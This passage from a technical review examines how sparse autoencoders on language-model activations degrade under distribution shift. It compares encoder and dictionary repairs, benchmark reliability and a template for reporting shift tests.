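The detection rate drops by 22 points with the encoder but only 8 with FISTA, so the encoder accounts for 14 points of the loss. Replacing the dictionary recovers another 6 points on the target data. That figure may overstate how much of the loss the original dictionary caused, because the new dictionary also benefits from specialising in the target text. The shares depend on the order of the swaps, since each encoder was trained to work with its own dictionary.

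If FISTA turned on the "living room" latent for the French phrase, the encoder would be at fault. If the latent stayed off, the cause could be the dictionary, the language model or too high a λ. If a probe trained on the English activations also worked on the French ones, the two languages would share a direction that the SAE could have learned, which would help rule out the language model.

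## Choosing a repair

The result of the swap test should guide the choice of repair, rather than general claims about SAEs. The published abstract of Barin-Pacela and colleagues says that the amortisation gap "dominates all other error sources", whereas a later version attributes the error to the dictionary. Researchers have tested most repairs only on data like the training data, and a repair that improves the codes there may not help after a shift.

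### Solving for the code at test time

If FISTA finds accurate codes with the SAE's own dictionary, the evaluator can keep using FISTA in place of the encoder, without further training.

The drawback is the amount of computation, which Barin-Pacela and colleagues put at 100 to 300 iterations per activation. They suggest computing the dot products between all pairs of directions in advance, so that each iteration needs only one multiplication, but the compute for that multiplication grows with the square of the number of latents. For an SAE with 16,384 latents on Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, it takes as much compute as seven passes through the encoder. Without the precomputation, each iteration multiplies by the dictionary twice, which takes only as much as two passes, so the precomputed version is slower for SAEs of this shape.

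On synthetic data, FISTA helped most on withheld combinations, and this is the best evidence that any encoder repair works under shift. The tests on real language models used text similar to the training data, and their results were mixed.

An option that takes less compute is to start from the encoder's code and refine it with a few ISTA steps. Sun and colleagues call this semi-amortised inference, and their less amortised methods reduced absorption and other faults. According to an online summary of their paper, going from 5 steps to 50 reduced one SAE's normalised reconstruction error from 0.477 to 0.046, but its absorption rate stayed about the same (0.110 and 0.121). Reconstruction error is therefore a poor basis for choosing the number of steps. In synthetic tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, starting from the encoder's code gave TopK SAEs a modest advantage in the first 10 iterations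 and other SAEs almost none.

### Building the steps into the encoder

In LISTA, each layer stands in for one ISTA iteration and computes

h_new = S(A_t h + B_t y)

where A_t and B_t are learned matrices that differ from layer to layer, and S sets small entries to zero. ISTA has the same form, but the dictionary determines its matrices. Because LISTA learns them instead, it can match FISTA's accuracy in 10 to 20 layers.

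The matrix A_t has a row and a column for every latent, so ten encoder layers for the Gemma SAE above would have about 3 billion weights, more than Gemma-2-2B itself. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore calls such encoders computationally intractable at the scale of large language models.

Reusing the SAE's own weights in every step avoids this problem. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, a 2026 blog post, describes how Anthropic's model Claude built such an encoder while running its own experiments on SynthSAEBench. The encoder and several other changes together raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 as the maximum) from 0.88 to 0.97, as high as a supervised probe's. With more than three steps, the SAE explained more variance but tracked the true features less well. On real language models, the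 original step size seemed to break the SAE, and any gain from smaller steps was too small to distinguish from noise. The post estimates that testing one such change properly can cost more than $1,000.

None of these tests involved a distribution shift. LISTA is still amortised because it learns its weights from training data, and it could fail on a combination missing from that data, as the 256-unit encoder did in the three-concept experiment.

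A reader of the post reported an even higher F1 score, 0.989, with a method that removes doubtful latents after encoding. For each active latent j, it computes

score = d_j · (y − ŷ) + h_j‖d_j‖²

A latent's score measures how far the activation still points along the latent's direction after subtracting what the other latents contribute. If the score is below a threshold, the method turns the latent off.

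The method works well on the earlier example with four concepts in three dimensions. For the pair d2 + d3, the encoder wrongly turns on concept 1, giving concepts 1, 2 and 3 a strength of 1 each. Concepts 2 and 3 already account for the whole activation, so concept 1 scores 0, while the other two score 0.5. A threshold of 0.1 removes the false reading on all three problem pairs and keeps every correct latent. The method adds little computation, but it can't restore a latent that the encoder missed. The reader had not tried it on a real language model.

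### Matching pursuit and overlapping directions

In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built an SAE that uses matching pursuit as its encoder. Like orthogonal matching pursuit, the encoder selects latents one at a time, but it sets each latent's strength to the dot product of its direction with the remainder and never revises that strength later.

This causes an error whenever two active directions overlap. Suppose an activation is α₁d₁ + α₂d₂, where both directions have length 1, their dot product is ρ, and α₁ is larger than α₂. The first step picks d₁ and gives it the strength

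h₁ = d₁ · (α₁d₁ + α₂d₂) = α₁ + ρα₂

instead of α₁. The remainder is α₂(d₂ − ρd₁), so the second step gives d₂ the strength

h₂ = α₂(1 − ρ²)

instead of α₂. With α₁ = 1, α₂ = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, matching pursuit returns 1.48 and 0.51. FISTA with a small λ returns almost exactly 1 and 0.8, because it adjusts both strengths together.

Under a co-occurrence shift, this error can change what a classifier detects. If the two concepts always appear together in the labelled data, a threshold of 1.2 on the first latent detects concept 1 every time. When concept 1 later appears alone at strength 1, the first latent has a value of 1, which is below the threshold, so the classifier misses the concept.

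Matching pursuit can also pick a wrong latent and keep it. In the four-concept example, the activation d2 + d4 has a dot product of 1.21 with concept 1's direction and 1.00 with each of d2 and d4. Matching pursuit therefore picks concept 1 first, then adds concept 2 at strength 0.40. After two steps, it has included concept 1, which is absent, and missed concept 4.

Unlike a one-pass encoder, the method selects a latent and then compares the other directions with what remains of the activation, so two overlapping latents don't both count the same part. Costa and colleagues also show that no step increases the reconstruction error. An evaluator can therefore allow more steps on harder text without retraining, whereas SAEs trained with a fixed number of active latents often get worse when that number changes.

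In their synthetic tests on concepts arranged in a tree, this SAE preserved the relations within and between levels better than the other types. They also found meaningful features in image models and in a model that combines images and text. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports similar benefits on small images of handwritten digits. In Vompa's test on Qwen3-4B, an SAE that added one latent at a time disturbed the model's predictions less than a one-pass SAE. These results are about how well the method represents familiar data, so they are weak grounds for choosing it to handle a shift.

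### Separate encoders for groups of latents

LocA-SAE, which Sun and colleagues propose as a compromise between one shared encoder and per-sample inference, divides the latents into groups according to their angular variance. For latent j, this is

angular variance = 1 − ‖μ_j‖

where μ_j is the average of the activations on which the latent fires, after scaling each to length 1. If all those activations point the same way, the angular variance is 0. If half point in one direction and half in a perpendicular one, it is 0.29. Sun and colleagues treat a high value as a sign that the latent mixes several concepts. This is only a rough guide, because a latent for a single common concept can also fire in many different contexts.

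The online summary describes eight groups that share one dictionary. Each group has its own encoder and its own limit on active latents, ranging from one to six. Training starts from an ordinary SAE and then fine-tunes the group encoders. Each latent in an ordinary SAE already has its own row of encoder weights, so the separate limits may matter more than the separate encoders.

For an SAE on Pythia, the summary gives an absorption rate of 0.225 with the ordinary encoder, 0.134 with semi-amortised inference and 0.055 with LocA-SAE. But these are improvements on a very poor SAE, since the ordinary encoder's normalised reconstruction error was 1.499, worse than always guessing the same activation.

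Sun and colleagues did not design LocA-SAE for distribution shift, and its fixed limits on active latents per group could be a weakness there. If the target text contains many concepts from a group limited to one or two active latents, the encoder has to drop most of them.

The table compares the computation needed for one activation using the Gemma SAE above, assuming 50 active latents. It counts only multiplications, in units of one pass through the ordinary encoder.

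| Method | Encoder passes | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoder | 1 | None |
| FISTA, 100–300 iterations | 200–600 | Choosing λ |
| FISTA with precomputed dot products | 700–2,100 | Storing 268 million dot products |
| LISTA, 10–20 layers | 80–160 | Training 3–6 billion weights |
| Matching pursuit, 50 steps | 50, or about 1 with precomputed dot products | Training a new SAE; the steps must run one after another |
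| LocA-SAE | about 1 | Fine-tuning the group encoders |

### Adding directions to the dictionary

If the dictionary lacks directions needed to represent the target text, the evaluator has to train on that text. Koriagin and colleagues compared several ways of doing this, using a billion tokens of target text for each. Their method, SAE Boost, leaves the original SAE unchanged and trains a small second SAE to predict its reconstruction error. The second SAE has 1,024 latents, with about five active per token. Its output is added to the original reconstruction.

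The other methods change or extend the original SAE. Extension adds 1,024 latents and trains only those. Stitching fine-tunes a copy of the SAE, then moves the 1,024 latents that changed most into the original. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. The table gives the unexplained variance (lower is better) for the Qwen2.5-7B SAE after adapting it to chemistry or Russian.

| Method | Chemistry | Web pages, after chemistry | Russian | Web pages, after Russian |
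|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.429 | 0.281 | 0.545 | 0.281 |
| SAE Boost | 0.284 | 0.281 | 0.275 | 0.281 |
| Extension | 0.274 | 0.286 | 0.259 | 0.292 |
| Stitching | 0.410 | 0.285 | 0.495 | 0.298 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.163 | 0.552 | 0.171 | 0.483 |

Full fine-tuning reconstructed the target text best but made reconstruction much worse on other text. After fine-tuning on chemistry, the SAE's error on web pages nearly doubled, even though it used 95 latents per token there instead of 50. An SAE adapted to one domain may therefore perform worse on another domain than the original SAE.

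SAE Boost achieved 55% of full fine-tuning's improvement on chemistry and 72% on Russian, with no measurable loss on web pages. Extension did slightly better on both targets but used more latents and did slightly worse on web pages than before. SAE Boost can also cover several domains at once. With second SAEs for chemistry, Russian and UN debates running together, the unexplained variance on web pages was still below 0.29.

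In SAE Boost, a second SAE trained on too few tokens can harm the reconstruction of general text. Koriagin and colleagues found that training on fewer than 100 million tokens could reduce the variance explained by up to 31%, and that this interference fell below 1% after about 200 million. Testing only on the target text would not reveal the problem, so they advise monitoring performance on both kinds of text during training.

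An SAE can reconstruct better without learning new concepts. The blog post *Domain-specific SAEs* compares a general SAE's features before and after fine-tuning on school physics textbooks. The features stayed very similar, which suggests that the SAE improved its reconstruction without learning many physics concepts. An SAE specialised in the subject seemed better for rare features. SAE Boost's latents, by contrast, were less similar to the original SAE's latents than those from extension or stitching were. One SAE Boost latent detects oxygen in chemical contexts, while the three original latents most similar to it concern numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk.

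SAE Boost does not repair the old latents. If the "living room" latent misses a French phrase, the missing direction remains in the reconstruction error, and the second SAE may learn a new latent for it, but a classifier built on the old latent will still miss the phrase. The evaluator therefore has to label the new latents and repeat the single-concept tests, which Koriagin and colleagues did not do under shift. Smith and colleagues tested their chat-tuned SAEs under shift, on new jailbreaks, and found only a partial improvement.

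*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) describes a way to build a dictionary when training on a billion tokens is impractical. It reports that dictionaries trained in minutes on one million tokens reconstruct activations about as well as SAEs trained on hundreds of millions. Compared with SAEs, ITDA gave similar or slightly worse language model loss on Pythia models, but substantially worse loss on Gemma 2.

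An evaluator could also improve an existing dictionary with classical dictionary learning. On synthetic data with 100 concepts, Barin-Pacela and colleagues reached the same accuracy in about 5 rounds when they started from a TopK SAE's dictionary as in about 50 rounds from a random start. With 5,000 or more concepts, neither start led to a good dictionary.

### Separating concepts that occur together

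If the latents mix concepts that nearly always occur together in the training text, more text of the same kind won't help. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* instead swaps each token for an ellipsis with probability 0.3 before the language model processes the passage. The SAE then trains on the resulting activations. If "Christmas" and "December" each appear once in a passage, about 30% of the training copies that keep "Christmas" will lack "December".

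With 20 active latents per token, masking raised the score for avoiding absorption from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia-160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma-2-2B. On Pythia, it lowered the variance explained from 72.2% to 71.3%. But with 80 or more active latents on Gemma, masking made the absorption scores slightly worse.

Masking is one of the few repairs that researchers have tested on shifted data with real language models. It raised the average AUC of probes on the latents by 1.48% on Pythia and 2.4% on Gemma across the eight shifted datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, but probes on the raw activations still did better. These gains are small enough that differences between random seeds could account for much of them. The datasets mainly test probe shift, so they don't show how much masking helps with text unfamiliar to the SAE.

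The method requires training a new SAE, which took 500 million tokens here. It can weaken the link between two concepts, but it can't create a combination that the training text lacks.

Sparse shift autoencoders use pairs of texts to separate concepts. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" each involve five concepts but differ in only three. The method subtracts one text's activation from the other's and learns to reconstruct the difference from as few concept changes as possible. Nobody has to label the changes, and the pairs can come from Wikipedia or a language model.

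The guarantee that this recovers the changing concepts, up to order and scale, rests on four assumptions:

- Activations are linear in the concepts.
- The directions of the concepts that vary within pairs are linearly independent, so there can't be more of them than the activation has dimensions.
- No fixed weighted sum of the concept changes is zero in every pair.
- For each varying concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed include changes in all the others. The sizes of the changes also have to vary continuously.

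The second assumption lets the method avoid the amortisation gap. The model may still store more concepts than it has dimensions, but the concepts that stay fixed within a pair cancel out in the subtraction. In the four-concept example, the assumption holds if the pairs change only concepts 2, 3 and 4, and a linear encoder can then recover those changes exactly. It fails if the pairs between them change all four concepts, because there are only three dimensions.

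The proof also assumes that training finds the best solution, with the right number of latents and the right average number of changes. In practice, researchers know neither number, and the method penalises the total size of the changes instead of counting them. The guarantee does not cover concepts that never changed in the training pairs, so it does not protect against a target text with new kinds of change.

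Sparse shift autoencoders were stable under a co-occurrence shift in tests by Mueller and colleagues. This evidence is direct, but it comes from generated sentences with only four labelled concepts. The method also describes differences between texts, so it suits evaluators who can compare each prompt with a matched one better than those who need to monitor single activations.

### When to use a supervised probe instead

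If the evaluator knows which concept to look for and has labelled examples, a probe on the raw activations is usually the better choice. Such probes beat SAE probes in most of the comparisons on real language models described earlier, including those on new jailbreaks. They need only labelled examples and one dot product per activation, which is far less than any repair that retrains an SAE needs.

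Probes can fail under shift too. In one synthetic test by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, with 100 concepts and 1,000 or more training examples, a linear probe had an accuracy of 0.68 on withheld combinations of concepts, compared with 0.88 for codes from classical dictionary learning. If the evaluator can predict the new combinations, adding labelled examples of them to the probe's training data is an easy precaution.

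An unsupervised featuriser is still useful when the evaluator does not know what to look for, as in an audit for a concealed objective. It can also reveal misleading cues in the labelled data, such as the question marks that Smith and colleagues found. The evaluator can use the featuriser to suggest concepts, then train probes to detect them.

### From fault to remedy

After any repair, the evaluator should repeat the earlier tests on the original data, the target data and any other domain where the featuriser will be used.

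| Diagnosed fault | Remedy | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder is at fault, and there are few texts to analyse | FISTA with the SAE's dictionary | 200–600 encoder passes per activation; no training | Moderate: it helped on withheld synthetic combinations, but tests on real models used familiar text |
| The encoder is at fault, and there is too much text for FISTA | A few refinement steps, or LocA-SAE | A few extra passes, or fine-tuning | Weak: fewer faults on familiar data, with no test under shift |
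| The encoder counts overlapping directions twice | Matching pursuit or LISTA | Training a new SAE | Weak: mostly familiar data, and LISTA gave no clear gain on language models |
| The dictionary lacks directions for the target text, and the SAE must still work elsewhere | SAE Boost or added latents | At least 200 million target tokens for SAE Boost; a billion in the tests | Good for reconstruction; untested for concept detection under shift |
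| The dictionary lacks directions, and only the target text matters | Full fine-tuning or a new SAE | About a billion target tokens; can nearly double the error on other text | Good for reconstruction; a partial improvement in detecting new jailbreaks |
| Latents mix concepts that usually occur together | Masked regularisation | Training a new SAE on about 500 million tokens | Weak: small gains on eight shifted datasets |
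| Latents mix concepts, and paired texts can vary them separately | Sparse shift autoencoder | Collecting pairs and training on their differences | Moderate: a proof under strong assumptions, and stable results on generated sentences |
| No latent tracks a known concept, but labels exist | Supervised probe on raw activations | A few hundred labelled examples | Strongest on real models, though probes can also fail on new combinations |
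| A probe trained on labelled target data also fails | Check the labels, then try another layer or a nonlinear probe | Depends on the cause | No test shows that repairing the SAE would help |

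## What benchmark scores support and how to report results

Researchers usually compare SAEs by their scores on SAEBench, a public suite of tests. A good score is weak evidence that an SAE, original or repaired, will work on the target data, because nearly all of the tests use the same kind of data for fitting and scoring.

### What SAEBench measures

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 200 SAEs of seven types, all trained on the Pile, on eight metrics. SAEs that reconstructed activations well did not reliably score well on the other metrics. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones, reconstructed activations slightly worse than the leading types but separated concepts better. The last column of the table gives the kind of shift, if any, that each metric involves.

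| Metric | What it measures | Shift involved |
|---|---|---|
| Core metrics | Reconstruction, loss recovered and number of active latents | Slight: the SAEs trained on the Pile, and the test text is web pages |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can predict from a latent's description where it fires | None |
| Sparse probing | Accuracy of a probe on one, two or five latents | None by design |
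| Absorption | How often other latents take over from a latent for a word's first letter | None, though new text can make this fault more frequent |
| RAVEL (causal editing) | Whether changing latents can move Paris to Japan while its people still speak French | None by design |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge and spares other subjects | Slight: latents chosen on biology texts, tested on multiple-choice questions |
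| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing the latents for a misleading cue repairs a biased probe | Co-occurrence shift in the probe's data only |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing one class's latents harms only that class's probe | None |

Sparse probing comes closest to the single-concept test described earlier. It covers 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as recognising a profession from a short biography. For each task, researchers average every latent over the tokens of a text and use 4,000 examples to choose latents and fit a probe, as in that test. They score the probe on 1,000 other examples from the same dataset, so the result measures its in-distribution performance.

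The text may still be unfamiliar to the SAE, but the metric does not compare it with familiar text, so nobody can tell how much of a low score is due to featuriser shift. For SAEs trained on the Pile, at least two of the five sources are familiar, because the Pile contains European Parliament proceedings and GitHub code. The earlier comparison of dictionary learning with SAEs on Gemma and Pythia used scores of this kind.

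SCR looks like a test of robustness. Researchers train a probe to recognise a profession from biographies in which, say, all the doctors are men and everyone else is a woman, so the probe can rely on either profession or gender. They set the latents most associated with gender to zero, usually 10 of them, and test the same probe on biographies in which profession and gender are independent. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that this restores:

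SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased)

A_biased and A_ablated are the probe's accuracy before and after the removal, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained on balanced data. For example, if these accuracies were 0.70, 0.75 and 0.95, SCR would be (0.75 − 0.70)/(0.95 − 0.70) = 0.2.

The change in combinations affects only the probe. The SAE's training text need not differ from the test text, so a high SCR score doesn't show that the SAE handles new combinations. Testing that requires an SAE trained on text without the combination, as in the restaurant-review design. The researchers also need labels for gender, so they must know the misleading cue in advance.

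### Chanin's audit

Several of these scores are also unreliable measures of what they are meant to measure. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) applied three checks to six of the suite's evaluations, including sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing that uses the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues.

For the first check, Chanin ran each evaluation five times with different random seeds on the same Gemma Scope SAE, so any difference between runs was noise. The second check used synthetic activations from SynthSAEBench, which have 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on them and measured how well each metric's ranking of the SAEs agreed with their true quality, defined as the dictionary cosine described earlier, which Chanin calls MCC. For the third check, Chanin saved checkpoints of four SAEs over 1.5 billion tokens of training. A good score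 should improve with training and differ between SAEs by more than it fluctuates from one checkpoint to the next.

| Metric | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference | Rank correlation with true quality | During training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 | not tested | improves |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 | 0.65 to 0.76 (with 4 latents) | improves |
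| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65 | falls for two of four SAEs |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 | falls |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.039 | −0.03 | improves |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.039 | 0.60 | falls |

The smallest reliable difference is for comparing two SAEs with one run each, at the 95% level. For TPP with 10 latents, this difference is larger than the score itself.

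Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using TPP and SCR. The case against TPP is clear at its usual setting of 10 latents, where the score is mostly noise and unrelated to quality. SCR with 10 latents tracked quality in the main synthetic test, but it ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true directions and strengths, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On variants of the synthetic data, its correlation with quality ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. Karvonen and colleagues emphasise results with 20 latents, but SCR also fell during training at that setting, for the same two SAEs. Researchers still use both metrics; for example, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), published six months after the audit, reports them.

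Sparse probing did better, but it saturates and depends only on the encoder. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single synthetic features, although their dictionary cosines ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. When Chanin shuffled the dictionary's directions among the latents of a Gemma Scope SAE, the sparse probing score went from 0.858 to 0.857 and automated interpretability stayed at 0.790, while RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290. A faulty dictionary can therefore lower a probing score only if the fault has also affected the encoder.

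Small improvements are hard to detect with any of these metrics. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished them, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. A repair that raises a benchmark score by a point or two may have changed nothing. The audit's second check used mostly one synthetic dataset, its third used only one language model, and none of its checks involved a distribution shift.

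### Scores that random SAEs can reach

A score also needs a baseline. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs in which one part stays random:

- With a frozen decoder, the dictionary's directions stay random and the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
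- With a frozen encoder, the encoder's weights stay random, while its thresholds and the dictionary learn.

In the paper's main comparison, these baselines roughly match trained SAEs on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90 for the SAEs), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The fuller results for Gemma-2-2B show that the probing and editing figures come from different baselines.

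| Measure | Trained SAE | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.852 | 0.570 | 0.785 | 0.475 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.659 | 0.638 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.554 | 0.728 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on all three measures. Trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, across two types of SAE and three layers from two language models.

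The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than its name implies. A direction whose cosine with its starting point is 0.8 can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with a concept's direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A frozen decoder is also a weak control for sparse probing, which uses only the encoder. The frozen encoder is a better control, and it still scores 0.638, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Random encoder weights account for about three-fifths of the trained SAE's lead over guessing, probably because some of the 73,728 latents match any given concept by chance.

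*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) had earlier randomised the language model's weights instead. SAEs trained on its activations could still get high interpretability scores, although the model had learned no concepts. A label can therefore predict where a latent fires just because the latent follows patterns in the text, such as particular words.

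### What a shift test has to add

An SAE can score well on familiar data while missing features it would need after a distribution shift. Korznikov and colleagues generated synthetic activations from 3,200 features, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the features, but the other three types recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. If the rare features became common in new data, those three types would lack most of the directions they needed.

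A shift test therefore needs scores on both familiar and target data for the SAE, for a probe on raw activations, as in the single-concept test, and for a random baseline. Chanin used a baseline that is easy to build, an encoder with random weights and one threshold set to activate as many latents as the real SAE. Its sparse-probing score was 0.744, compared with 0.858 for the real SAE. If the real SAE does no better than this baseline on the target data, training its encoder did not help with the tested concept on that data.

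Comparing how far two SAEs' scores drop must also allow for noise. The comparison involves four scores instead of two, so if all four are equally noisy, the smallest reliable difference grows by a factor of √2, from 0.008 to 0.011 for sae-probes with five latents. These figures cover only evaluation noise, and SAEs trained from different seeds will vary more.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

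Even a well-measured drop supports only some conclusions. Joshi and colleagues argue in *Position* that a claim about a model's internals should be no stronger than the kind of evidence behind it can support. They take three levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and illustrate them with a model's refusal of harmful requests.

| Level | Question | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
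|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change refusal? | It does, on average, under the tested conditions | The same change will work on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | For this one prompt, would a different activation have led to refusal? | It would have, for this prompt | The same holds for other prompts |

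Most of the evidence about SAEs under shift is correlational. A fall in a probe's score shows that the latents predict the concept less well on the target data, but not why. The swap test intervenes on the SAE, so it can support the claim that the encoder causes part of the loss. Because it doesn't change the language model, it can't show that the model uses the concept. Better average scores from SAEs trained on chat text don't establish the counterfactual claim that such an SAE would have caught a particular jailbreak.

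In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues checked how often interpretability papers claim more than their evidence supports. They compared the level of claim each method supports with the level the wording suggests, using 186 claims from 50 papers. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% had wording that could imply a higher level than the method supports (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). In most of these, the gap was one level, typically because the paper described an intervention as if it had revealed the only mechanism for a behaviour.

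That percentage depends heavily on how one reads ordinary verbs. Under the coding rules, "encodes" is a counterfactual claim, but a checklist in the same paper lists "X encodes Y" as an example of association. When Joshi and colleagues excluded claims whose gap rested only on conventional wording, the figure fell to 47%. The rules also made no allowance for hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes".

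Language models did most of the classification. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main results with human oversight, and seven models then repeated the classification with a fixed prompt. Their agreement on the level of the wording was 0.56 (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect), below the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance. In the repeat run, Claude Opus 4.5 classified 41.9% of claims as having a gap. The pilot is reasonable evidence that loose wording is common, but the percentage is uncertain, and Joshi and colleagues stress that the percentage doesn't measure whether the findings are correct.

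### Is success on a task enough?

Some researchers think a latent's usefulness matters more than its meaning. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls for measuring progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can test now in place of the real goal. It also recommends trying simple methods such as prompting and probing first, and designing new ones only if those fail. On this view, if a probe on latents catches harmful requests in a well-chosen test, the evaluator can rely on it without proving that the latents match the model's own concepts. The team's earlier test on new jailbreaks took this approach, and the simple probe performed best.

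Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is evidence about the goal only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. A latent for blunt wording, for example, would pass a test in which all the harmful requests are blunt. They blame the same failure of identification for the poor results of SAE probes under shift. *Balancing Rigor and Utility A Review of A Pragmatic Vision* supports the pragmatic approach but warns that the more researchers optimise a proxy, the more likely it is to drift away from the goal.

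The strength of the reply depends on whether evaluators can sample the target data. If they have enough labelled target examples, they can measure performance directly, and the pragmatic view is right that they needn't explain it. They can't do this for jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet, so to predict performance on those they need some evidence of why the probe works, such as its results on withheld combinations. Proofs of identifiability help less than the reply suggests, because their assumptions may also fail on the new data.

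### A reporting template

A reader of a shift test needs to know what changed, how much accuracy fell compared with the baselines, and how far the conclusion extends. The template below combines these points with a checklist from Joshi and colleagues, in which researchers list the alternatives they haven't ruled out and the conditions to which a claim applies. The example and all its figures are invented. It begins with the scores, which are AUCs with 95% margins of error.

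| Method | English messages | Polish translations | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the SAE's latents | 0.96 ± 0.02 | 0.81 ± 0.04 | 0.15 ± 0.04 |
| Probe on FISTA's codes, same dictionary | 0.96 ± 0.02 | 0.90 ± 0.03 | 0.06 ± 0.03 |
| Probe on raw activations | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0.04 ± 0.03 |
| Probe on a random encoder | 0.78 ± 0.04 | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 0.04 ± 0.05 |

| Item | Example entry (invented) |
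|---|---|
| Featuriser and training data | A TopK SAE with 32,768 latents for one layer of a chat model, trained on a billion tokens of web text, about 95% of it English |
| Target data | Messages from Polish customers to a company's chatbot |
| Concept and labelled data | Requests for another person's private details; 1,000 English messages for choosing latents, setting λ and fitting probes, and 500 others for testing, half of them positive, in English and in Polish translation |
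| Shift tested | A change of language: featuriser shift, because Polish is rare in the SAE's training text, and probe shift, because the probes trained only on English |
| Baselines | A probe on raw activations, and a probe on a random encoder with as many active latents as the SAE |
| Errors at a fixed threshold | At the threshold that gives 5% false alarms in English, the SAE probe misses 20% of positive messages in English and 66% in Polish |
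| Uncertainty | Margins from resampling the test messages; only one SAE, so variation between SAE seeds is unknown |
| Located fault | Mostly the encoder, since FISTA reduces the drop from 0.15 to 0.06; the raw probe also loses 0.04, so the language model or the English-only probe data may explain much of the rest |
| Alternatives not ruled out | Other latents might work in Polish; real customers may write differently from translators |
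| Claim in one sentence | On Polish translations of English customer messages, a probe on this SAE's latents detects requests for private details less accurately than on the originals (AUC 0.81 against 0.96), and solving for the codes with the same dictionary removes more than half of the loss |

The test covers one SAE, one concept and translated text, so it does not support the general claim that SAEs do not work in Polish. The evaluator would also need to test a second SAE, trained on more Polish text but otherwise identical, to show that the shortage of Polish in the training data caused the poor result.
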